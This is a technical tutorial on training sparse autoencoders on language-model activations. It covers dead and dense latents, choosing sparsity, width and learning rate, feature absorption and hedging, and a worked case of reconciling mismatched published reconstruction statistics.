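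Anthropic's recipe may work for the models it was designed for, since fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. But centring takes little compute, and a learner's only good reason to omit it is to copy a published recipe exactly. If the encoder doesn't subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$, the learner has to subtract the centre from the data instead.

Centring doesn't help when nearly all the variation lies in a few directions. In Evo1, a DNA model, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those directions take nearly all the places in a TopK SAE, and 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training after centring. Whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, removed this problem. Language models can have a milder version of it. Earlier research linked dead latents to the low-rank outputs of attention blocks, which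 matters for a learner who trains an SAE on those outputs.

### Other remedies and what they cost

**Resampling** periodically gives dead latents new weights. Anthropic's 2023 version points them towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. It requires extra training because the loss jumps after each reset and takes time to settle. Bloom's earlier run of a billion tokens included three resets. Resampling is also less effective in wide SAEs. Anthropic sometimes still found more than half of the latents dead in very large ones.

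**Ghost gradients**, which Anthropic introduced in January 2024, give dead latents a gradient through an extra loss. A second pass through the SAE uses only the dead latents and replaces their ReLU with an exponential, whose value and slope are positive even when $u_i$ is negative. The extra loss compares their combined output with the reconstruction error of the main pass. Reducing this loss usually requires raising the dead latents' values, which makes some of them start firing again. Anthropic estimated that this roughly doubles the SAE's compute.

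Bloom's code applied the ReLU before the exponential, so a dead latent's negative value became 0 and its exponential was 1 on every token. The extra loss could still change the decoder directions, but it sent no gradient to the encoder, which decides whether a latent fires. The results looked good anyway because Bloom had also halved the SAE's width, and narrower SAEs have fewer dead latents. Someone spotted the error the day after the SAEs came out, and Bloom later found that a correct version did reduce the number of dead latents.

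Two simple checks would have caught the bug. One is to change the width and the remedy in separate runs. The other is to run one backward pass with only the extra loss and print the gradient of the dead latents' encoder vectors, which was exactly zero in Bloom's version.

Anthropic had a different bug, which marked every latent as dead for the first part of training. Fixing it made the training loss slightly worse. By March 2024, after other changes to its training process, Anthropic no longer saw a meaningful benefit from ghost gradients.

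**AuxK** works in a similar way but takes only the dead latents with the highest values and keeps the ReLU. In a typical setup, up to 256 dead latents try to reconstruct the residual $r$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|r-\hat{r}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{r}$ is their reconstruction. It needs little extra arithmetic, because the encoder has already computed the values. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints with these settings.

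AuxK can greatly reduce the number of dead latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that on the language model Qwen3-8B, 61% to 83% of a standard SAE's latents were dead without AuxK, depending on the layer, compared with about 0% in the main runs that used it. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 in SAEs trained on text embeddings for medical search. With only three seeds, the margin of error on the 38 is 116, but the reduction is far larger than that.

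AuxK gives no gradient to a dead latent whose $u_i$ is negative, because the ReLU sets its output to zero in the auxiliary loss too. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK works mostly by preventing $u_i$ from falling below zero for more latents during training. That helps at a moderate γ, but at a γ of 30 or above, most dead latents were already below zero at the start. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the auxiliary ReLU with one that lets a small signal through for negative values. In a small artificial test, this restored the gradient to latents with negative $u_i$.

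The definition of "dead" also determines when AuxK switches on. A trial run of 1,000 steps with 4,096 tokens each covers about 4.1 million tokens. If a latent must be silent for 10 million tokens to count as dead, AuxK never switches on during that run, so testing it there requires a shorter window.

**Warm-up and initialisation** can prevent latents from dying. Raising $\lambda$ gradually helps, and Bloom found that raising the learning rate gradually also kept latents alive. Gao and colleagues start each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder direction, so that a latent fires on inputs that its direction already helps to reconstruct. With this initialisation and AuxK, 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents, compared with up to 90% in tests with neither.

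Anthropic's January 2025 recipe sets each encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token at the start of training. This also compensates for the mean, since a latent that the mean shifts far below zero gets a large positive bias. But a target of 10,000 only suits a wide SAE. With 131,072 latents, each fires on about 7.6% of tokens at first. With 16,384, each would fire on about 61%, and with 8,192 the target is impossible. The recipe's small penalty on silent latents isn't limited by width, and it gives a gradient even to latents with negative pre-activations.

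Even with these remedies, an L1 penalty that is too strong or a learning rate that is too high can kill most of the latents in an SAE that started with none dead. Simon and colleagues raised the share of dead latents to about 80% in a centred SAE by increasing only the L1 coefficient.

### Nanda's cluster of rarely firing latents

Nanda's SAE had no truly dead latents, but about 60% of its latents fired rarely and formed a separate peak in the distribution of firing frequencies. Among these rare latents, 97.5% of the encoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average direction, while the decoder directions looked random. Removing all of the rare latents lowered the share of loss recovered from 92% to 91%.

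A second SAE, trained with a different seed, had a cluster with nearly the same encoder direction (similarity 0.96). This was the most puzzling result, because a training accident shouldn't repeat so exactly. Nanda also trained an SAE whose weights had to stay orthogonal to that direction, and it formed a new cluster around a different direction.

Anthropic offered an explanation in February 2024. The clustered latents put nearly all their encoder weight on the few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. After the encoder subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, each of these neurons has an almost constant value. If that value is −0.1, an encoder weight of 1 lowers $u_i$ by 0.1 on nearly every token, as a negative bias would. Each time a useless latent fires, training pushes its activation down, which it can do by growing these weights.

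On this account, the shared direction works as an off switch. It recurs across seeds because the weakly active neurons belong to the language model, which both SAEs share. A second cluster would also naturally form when the first direction is blocked, since other combinations of neurons could have the same effect. Anthropic confirmed some implications on larger models but presented the work as a short research note. The underlying cause, in this view, is the usual one, that an L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction.

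Because of this cluster, comparing two SAEs by matching only their latents' encoder vectors can be misleading. Most of Nanda's SAE would have looked reproducible by that measure, even though the part that recurred gave him no information about the text.

A fixed threshold can also fail, as it did in his code. Every 120 million tokens, the code reset the latents that fired on fewer than 1 token in 100,000. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the cluster's firing frequencies drifted above that threshold, and the resets stopped affecting those latents. A histogram of firing frequencies saved at each reset would show such a drift.

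### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

In early 2024, researchers mostly treated dense latents as a training fault. Bloom found that they greatly improved reconstruction but were generally uninterpretable, so they had made some earlier SAEs look better than they were. Initializing the bias at the geometric median seemed to help. This fits the explanation of dead latents above, since a large mean can make some latents fire on everything and others never fire.

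Anthropic had a similar problem with an early tanh penalty, which improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered but produced latents that were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and couldn't get rid of them.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that many dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, reflect something real in the language model. In their main experiment, they trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the directions its dense latents cover. When they removed those directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, it had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the dense latents came back. The result held at SAE widths of 16,384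 and 32,768.

This is good evidence that dense latents come from the activations rather than from accidents in training. It doesn't show that they are meaningful, because a large mean is also a property of the activations, and removing it could also remove dense latents. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues examined in other SAEs do point in nearly the same or opposite direction as the decoder bias.

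A constant offset is unlikely to explain most dense latents, because many of them come in antipodal pairs, in which the two encoder vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and so do the two decoder vectors. An SAE would need only one latent for a constant offset, but it needs two to represent a quantity that goes both above and below zero, since a latent's activation can't be negative. One of the two can be active on almost every token.

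To measure this, Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder vectors by that of their decoder vectors, and take the highest product for each latent. Two exactly opposite latents score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked and found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

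They sorted the dense latents in published Gemma 2 2B SAEs into six types:

| Type | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or passage | rank correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | the topic currently under discussion | over 75% of changes caused by steering go the predicted way |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | over 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in the output matrix's ten weakest directions |
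| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens most raised or most lowered share it |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
| PCA | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The position latents are the easiest to accept, because predicting a full stop depends on how far into the sentence a token is. Many of the nullspace latents are harder to interpret from text, but removing one of them changed the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. Much of that effect disappeared when the researchers froze the model's final normalisation step, which suggests that the model uses the latent's direction to adjust its confidence.

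The context-binding latents are the most surprising. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Steering with the pair moved the model's output towards whichever topic the latent had followed in that document. A judging model returned "unclear" 71% of the time when it compared the output with examples from other documents, and 4% of the time when the examples came from the same document. A learner who reads the top examples from many documents would probably dismiss such a latent as noise. Sun and colleagues don't rule out that such a latent represents a general property that is hard to name.

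The six types cover less than half of the dense latents, and even that share overstates how many are understood, because the PCA type describes a latent's direction but not its meaning. The researchers think some of the remaining latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may mix several real dense features, because SAE training does little to separate properties that are nearly always present together.

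The early and later views are therefore compatible. An SAE can have some dense latents that follow real properties of the text and others that come from an uncentred mean or, as Gao and colleagues observed, from an L0 that is too high. Eliminating every dense latent is therefore not a good goal. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 21 alphabet latents made up 20% of all dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents out of 16,384. A comparable SAE with several times as many would need an explanation.

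The count also depends on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for latents that are dense in one language but not in others. If a latent fires on 40% of Korean tokens and nothing else, its frequency is 40% on a Korean corpus and 0.4% on a corpus that is 1% Korean. A learner should therefore run two SAEs on the same sample before comparing their histograms.

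### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents become fewer as the sample grows | the latents are rare, not dead | count again on ten times as many tokens |
| Many latents are dead before the first training step | a large mean activation | measure γ, then set the bias to the geometric median |
| Many are still dead at the start after centring | variance lies in a few directions | find how many directions hold 99% of the variance, then try whitening |
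| Few are dead at first, many soon afterwards | sparsity penalty or learning rate too high early on | halve one of them, or lengthen its warm-up, in separate runs |
| A remedy doesn't change the number of dead latents | a bug, negative values behind a ReLU, or too long a window | print the encoder gradients that the extra loss gives dead latents |
| A separate hump of very rare latents | latents dying under the L1 penalty | check whether their encoder vectors are nearly parallel, then lower the penalty |
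| One latent fires on almost every token at a steady value | the latent is reconstructing the mean | compare its decoder direction with the mean activation |
| Two dense latents have opposite directions | a quantity that varies around zero | correlate it with token position, then compare examples within one document |
| Many unpaired latents fire on over 10% of tokens | L0 too high, or unusual text | compare L0 and the histogram with a reference SAE on the same text |

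## Tuning sparsity, width and learning rate

Making an SAE sparser usually makes its reconstructions worse, so people tune SAEs by plotting each one's L0 against its reconstruction error, or against the rise it causes in the language model's loss. A line through the points for one method is its trade-off curve, and a method counts as better if its curve lies lower. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports results for L1 SAEs trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. One with an L0 of 69 raised the model's loss by 0.14, and a sparser one with an L0 of 43 raised it by 0.23.

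The curve is useful for ruling out broken settings, but a better point on it doesn't necessarily mean better features. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. One of these had an L0 of only 28 at the same 0.14 rise in loss. But it left the activations in later layers much further from their normal values, so the model may have been computing similar predictions in a different way.

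On artificial data, an SAE with the correct feature directions can have a higher reconstruction error than one with incorrect directions at the same sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average (the true L0). At an L0 of 5, the SAE with exactly the right directions had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a normally trained SAE, whose latents were all mixtures of features, had an error of 2.73. Choosing between them from a plot of sparsity against reconstruction error would therefore favor the SAE with the wrong directions.

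### How the wrong L0 mixes features

A two-feature example from the same paper shows why. The features are perpendicular and have strength 1. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE has no biases, can use only one latent per token, and reconstructs the part of the activation that lies along that latent's direction.

| Direction of latent 1 | Error when feature 1 is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
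|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 × feature 1 + 0.4 × feature 2, scaled to length 1 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong on every token, but it never misses feature 2 completely. Its average error is less than half that of the correct latent.

The example holds latent 2 fixed along feature 2, where it never helps, because feature 2 never appears alone. If latent 2 could move, an even better solution would be for latent 1 to point along feature 1 and latent 2 along the sum of both features. The error would be zero, but no latent would represent feature 2 by itself.

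The argument extends to any number of features. Suppose latent $i$ fires on a token where feature $j$ is also present but the SAE has no activation left for it. Tilting latent $i$'s direction towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error on that token by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. On other tokens, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller. So training moves the latents away from the correct directions even if they start there.

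In an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a component of it, which was negative when the correlation was negative. Uncorrelated features didn't mix, although the proof implies that any two features that occur together should. The likely reason is that the proof leaves out the biases. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could end up with a negative component of "Harry Potter", and steering with it would push the model in a meaningless direction.

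An L0 that is too high also mixes features, presumably because the spare activations leave many ways to reconstruct the same input. On the 50-feature data, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents, while in one with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

Training also corrects an L0 that is too high more easily than one that is too low. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down gradually to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 didn't fully recover. Approaching a target L0 from above is therefore safer. An L1 warm-up tends to do this, since the penalty starts at zero.

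### Looking for the right L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a proxy. It is the average overlap between decoder directions, taken over all pairs of the SAE's $m$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

If two otherwise perpendicular latents each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Widespread mixing therefore raises the average similarity, $c_{\text{dec}}$. On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. For random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.029. Dead latents keep roughly random directions, so it is better to leave them out of the average.

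Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing performance, which measures how well a few latents classify text, peaked near the same L0 across more than 100 tasks. Most published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence most are too sparse.

The proxy is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. On one layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which can happen because BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better at high L0.

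Another test favors lower L0 values. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect a token's first letter. Single latents did this best at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50–100 in the second half. They missed many cases at a low L0 and gave many false positives at a high L0. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results because they vary by letter. The two tests' results may also differ because a probe that combines 16 latents can tolerate less precise ones.

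The right L0 also depends on width. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, its best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. So an L0 of 200 is not a target for a small SAE on GPT-2 small. A learner replicating a published SAE should match its L0 first and then use $c_{\text{dec}}$ to check whether that L0 was a good choice.

### Absorption and hedging

Feature absorption, described earlier with the "Lily" example, occurs when a general latent doesn't fire because a more specific one fires in its place. In one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

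Latent 1085's direction has only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much. Removing latent 1085's contribution made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

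Wider and sparser SAEs show more absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures absorption as the share of correctly classified tokens on which the letter's main latents fail and other latents take over. The rate was 22–32% for TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20–40, and at most 2.4% for every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more. ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8%, but below an L0 of about 50 their rates were low because they had no latent that properly represented the letter.

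Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that when an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, a latent for one feature takes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent. In the paper's simplest test, an SAE had one latent for two features, and the second feature appeared on 20% of the tokens that had the first and never without it. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

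| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Result | a general latent has gaps | a latent contains part of another feature |
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Features affected | one feature implies the other | any correlated features |
| Wider SAE | worse | better |
| Lower L0 | worse | slightly worse in BatchTopK SAEs |

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further. The old latents' decoder directions moved along the new ones, which shouldn't have happened if the old latents had been clean. The movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took over part of an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which pages use to link style sheets.

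No width avoids both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their first few latents form a very narrow SAE and therefore hedge. *Feature Hedging* gives each nested loss 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, and the resulting SAEs beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. Extra width can also go unused. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, tripling the width of a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B at the same L0 raised its share of dead latents to 89.4%.

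### A larger test with known features

*SynthSAEBench* combines these difficulties in artificial activations of realistic size. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can appear only if its parent is present, and siblings never appear together. The features also have weak random correlations with one another. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, as is almost certainly true of SAEs on language models. The experiment covered five architectures at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds per setting.

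Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstructions. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, reconstructed well without finding the true features. The highest Matryoshka F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct labels scored 0.97, so SAEs did worse than probes even on data that fits SAE assumptions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well. L1 SAEs matched the true directions best only when feature strengths varied widely.

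Matching pursuit has a similar weakness on a real model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.98 for matching pursuit on GPT-2 small at an L0 of 32, compared with 0.90 for BatchTopK. But 517 of the 3,072 matching pursuit latents were duplicates.

At an L0 of 15, dead latents became more common in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, even with an auxiliary loss to revive them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the drop in Matryoshka scores at low L0 to these dead latents rather than to the nested design. Using a separate auxiliary loss for each nested group reduced their number but didn't eliminate them. L1 SAEs avoided this problem as long as their penalty was increased gradually. Comparisons of architectures should therefore record dead latents alongside the scores.

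The benchmark's settings are guesses, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate. But one run takes 15–20 minutes on an H100, which costs less than $1 at the prices given earlier, so the benchmark is a good place to practise a sweep.

### Why a published coefficient may not transfer

For L1 SAEs, a published L0 is easier to reuse than a published coefficient. As with unnormalised activations in SAELens, making the vectors $a$ times as long multiplies the squared error by $a^2$ but the L1 sum only by $a$, so the coefficient acts like $\lambda/a$. Some code reverses this by dividing the squared error by the activations' variance $V$, which also grows by $a^2$. If $E$ and $S$ are the squared error and the L1 sum at the original scale, the loss is then

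$$\frac{a^2 E}{a^2 V} + \lambda a S = \frac{E}{V} + (\lambda a) S$$

and the coefficient acts like $\lambda a$. If the activations double in length, the same coefficient is half as strong without the division and twice as strong with it. A learner who doubled the coefficient to compensate, without noticing the division by variance, would make the penalty four times too strong.

Braun and colleagues don't divide by variance, and their results fit the $\lambda/a$ rule. In GPT-2 small, a coefficient of 4 gave an L0 of 18 at layer 2 and 69 at layer 6. A coefficient of 6 gave 43 at layer 6 and 163 at layer 10. Longer activation vectors in later layers weaken the penalty, as they probably did in Bloom's SAEs. Normalising the activations removes this difference in scale, but layers may still need different coefficients for other reasons.

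Averaging the squared error causes further confusion, as with Anthropic's coefficient of 0.004. Arthur Conmy, whose experiments on a one-layer model appear below, also averaged it and used coefficients of 0.008 to 0.016. If the inputs were the model's 2,048 neurons, these are equivalent to about 16 to 33 in code that sums the error. Braun and colleagues divide the coefficient they report by the number of dimensions before applying it.

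The practical solution is to choose a target L0 and adjust the coefficient until the SAE reaches it. *SynthSAEBench* automates this with a controller that changes the coefficient by at most 0.03% per step, raising it when L0 is above the target and lowering it when L0 is below.

### Learning rate, tokens and other settings

Conmy's *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* is an early attempt to rank the ingredients of a training recipe. It judged them by L0 and loss recovered on Nanda's one-layer GELU model, in this order:

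1. The width of the SAE.
2. Resampling dead latents. Loss recovered jumped after most resets, while plain random reinitialisation made it much worse.
3. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth at the start and after each reset, then raising it over 1,000 steps.
4. The learning rate itself. Lower rates killed fewer latents early on but seemed to lead to a higher L0 without better loss recovered.
5. Shuffling the activations.

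The three SAEs trained without shuffling seemed better than the shuffled runs that used the other four tricks. Conmy had expected them to be much worse, and he didn't recommend dropping shuffling. The documents were still in random order, which may have been enough.

The ranking is mostly of historical interest. The second and third tricks both concern resampling, which many newer recipes don't use. Many runs stopped early, including those behind the learning-rate result, and most of the SAEs were trained on only about 245 million tokens. Conmy checked the curves afterwards and thought undertraining couldn't explain the results, but he didn't test whether the latents were interpretable.

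Braun and colleagues give better evidence on learning rate. Rates above their default of 0.0005 left fewer live latents for the same performance. But at those rates L0 tended to fall at first and then climb steadily, especially in later layers, so measuring it halfway through a run would be misleading.

They also varied the number of tokens. About 51 million were clearly too few for an L1 SAE with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small, while 205 million and 819 million gave similar results. Increasing the width to 76,800 did not noticeably change the trade-off curve.

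There is less evidence on other settings. SAELens' documentation says that longer contexts give better SAEs but slow training, without giving figures. It is simplest to copy the reference SAE's context length, because an SAE trained on 128-token passages gets no training on later positions. Numerical precision should stay fixed during a sweep, since lowering it can change L0. Published batch sizes range from 1,024 vectors in *SynthSAEBench* to 16,384 in Braun and colleagues' GPT-2 small runs, and neither paper compares sizes. Halving the batch at a fixed token count doubles the number of Adam updates, so changing the batch size has part of the effect of changing the learning rate.

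### A small sweep

A learner who only wants to match a reference SAE can copy its width and L0 and tune the learning rate. The sweep below also tests whether other settings work better. It starts from a BatchTopK SAE on GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents and $k = 64$, and assumes Bloom's training speed of 28,000 tokens per second.

| Step | What changes | Runs | Tokens per run | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
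| Noise | only the seed | 3 | 50 million | 1.5 |
| Learning rate | a third and three times the starting value, two seeds each | 4 | 50 million | 2 |
| Sparsity | $k$ = 16, 32, 128 and 256 | 4 | 50 million | 2 |
| Width | half and double, two seeds each | 4 | 50 million | 2.3 |
| Confirmation | the two best settings, two new seeds each | 4 | 300 million | 12 |

The whole sweep takes about 20 hours on an A6000 and costs about $14 at $0.69 an hour. The learning rate comes first because a bad one spoils every later comparison. If a different width works best, nearby values of $k$ need another run, since the right L0 depends on width. Doubling $k$ each time covers a wide range with few runs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) doubles $k$ from 8 to 256 on Pythia 70M. With an L1 SAE, changing the learning rate or width also changes L0, so the learner has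 to retune the L1 coefficient before comparing runs.

The repeated seeds show how large a difference between runs must be before it is unlikely to be noise. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so a gap below about $2.8s$ could easily be noise. Averaging two seeds per setting lowers this threshold to about $2s$. On GPT-2 small at an L0 of 32, *Beyond SAEs* reports a standard deviation in explained variance of 0.02 for ReLU SAEs and less than 0.005 for TopK, so two single ReLU runs would have to differ by almost 0.06 to pass the threshold. Goodfire's precision study found that benchmark scores are noisy too. Agreement between seeds on individual latents is also noisy, and it depends on width and $k$.

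Three seeds give only a rough estimate of $s$. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half the measured value to six times it, so only a large gap justifies dropping a setting at this stage. Short runs also favour high learning rates and narrow SAEs, because both speed up learning. Warm-up and decay should take up the same fraction of a 50-million-token run as of a full one.

The learner should write down the selection rule first and apply it to text that the final evaluation won't use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, adds a term to the loss of SAEs on GPT-2 small and picks the term's weight in a separate sweep of 25 million tokens. It chooses the smallest weight that reduces a particular distortion by at least 10% while keeping reconstruction error within 1% of the baseline. For a replication, the rule could be the smallest rise in the model's loss at the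 chosen L0, with limits on dead latents and $c_{\text{dec}}$. Choosing $k$ requires a different rule, because a larger $k$ nearly always reconstructs better. The learner can look for the value of $k$ below which $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to rise sharply.

The confirmation runs need new seeds because the winner of a sweep has usually won partly by luck. If the two finalists swap places at 300 million tokens and the gap between them exceeds the noise, the longer runs are more trustworthy.

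## Checking reconstruction statistics against published ones

In early 2024, Sam Marks ran two of Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs through his own evaluation code and got much worse results than Bloom had published. Both were testing the same weights, so training couldn't explain the difference. They worked out the cause in the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. A learner whose numbers don't match a published table can follow similar steps.

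A large mismatch in reconstruction statistics is worth investigating because these statistics have little noise. When *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compared similar Matryoshka SAEs, only 7 of 34 metrics separated them more clearly than chance would, and 4 of those measured reconstruction.

### Two sets of numbers for the same SAEs

Bloom's table has a row for each layer, including these:

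| Layer | L0 | Explained variance | Live latents | Loss with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 99.15% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.68 | 98.37% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 4 | 33.14 | 95.77% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.29 | 93.08% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.79 | 91.12% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 93.30% | 100% | 3.57 |
| Intact model | | | | 3.3 |

Layer 0 here means the residual stream before the first transformer block, and layer 1 means the stream after it. The intact loss is reported to only one decimal place, so its real value could be anywhere from 3.25 to 3.35. The rise in loss at layer 0 could therefore be zero or as much as 0.07, so a learner has to measure the intact loss as well.

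Marks tested layers 1 and 7. These are the results of his second attempt, which used OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had trained on:

| | Layer 1, Bloom | Layer 1, Marks | Layer 7, Bloom | Layer 7, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.7 | 15 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Explained variance | 98% | 95% | 93% | 86% |
| Live latents | 83% | 46% | 100% | 96% |
| Loss with the SAE | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

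The close match in L0 suggested that Marks and Bloom were both feeding the SAEs roughly the right activations. Marks had counted live latents on only 8,192 tokens, far too few to detect rare ones. The losses were alarming, and he thought the bug was about equally likely to be in his code or Bloom's.

### Finding the cause

Marks first suspected padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a fixed length. Because padding is trivial to predict, its loss could be close to zero. If 27 of every 128 tokens were padding with zero loss, a true loss of 4.38 would average to 3.46, almost exactly Bloom's figure for layer 7. But the same padding would have lowered the intact model's loss from 3.3 to 2.6, and Bloom didn't think the data contained much of it.

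Bloom wondered whether the published losses came from one small, lucky batch at the end of training, but averaging over more batches gave similar values. Bloom then suggested that Marks had used the wrong hook point or different text. Marks had already checked that his activations matched those from a second library. Switching to OpenWebText reduced his squared error but raised the layer-1 loss from 5.95 to 6.45.

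Marks also asked Bloom to evaluate some of his SAEs. Bloom loaded one and got a high L0 and poor reconstruction. Adding the decoder bias to the activations beforehand seemed to fix both, which suggested that the two codebases handled that bias differently. But Marks's code subtracted the bias just as Bloom's did, and when Bloom tried the correction on the rest of Marks's SAEs, it helped only some of them.

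Another researcher, Logan Riggs, found the real cause by looking at how the SAEs performed at each position in a passage. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks's test passages could be any length. The SAEs performed much worse beyond token 128. When Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results.

So both sets of losses were correct. Bloom's measured how well the SAEs did the task they were trained for, and Marks's measured how well they would work on ordinary text. Bloom had also generated text with an SAE in place and found it about as good as usual, but that test can reveal a problem that starts at token 129 only if the samples are longer than 128 tokens.

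The likely reason is how GPT-2 represents position. It adds a different learned vector to the residual stream at each position, and an SAE trained on 128-token passages was never trained on the vector for position 200. At layer 0, the activation is just the token's vector plus the position's vector, so only the position's vector can be new. Pythia models encode position inside the attention blocks instead. Marks had trained an SAE on Pythia-70M, also with at most 128 tokens per passage, and it still worked well on longer text.

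This explanation is less certain for later layers, where activations are about ten times as long and the position vector is a small part of them. The damage is also smaller there, with Marks's loss 0.9 above Bloom's at layer 7 compared with 3.1 at layer 1.

*Llama Scope* (2024) reports a much smaller effect for Llama 3.1 8B, which also encodes position inside attention. The paper's SAEs were trained on 1,024-token passages. Near token 8,192, their squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55.

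### Explained variance and squared error

Marks noticed that Bloom's code computed the total variance without first subtracting the mean activation. This can matter a lot. Suppose the mean vector is twice as long as the vector of standard deviations. If the variance is 1 and the squared error is 0.1, then

$$\text{with the mean subtracted: } 1 - \frac{0.1}{1} = 90\% \qquad \text{without: } 1 - \frac{0.1}{1 + 2^2} = 98\%$$

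Bloom corrected the formula and got nearly the same values, so most of the gap in explained variance probably came from the longer passages too.

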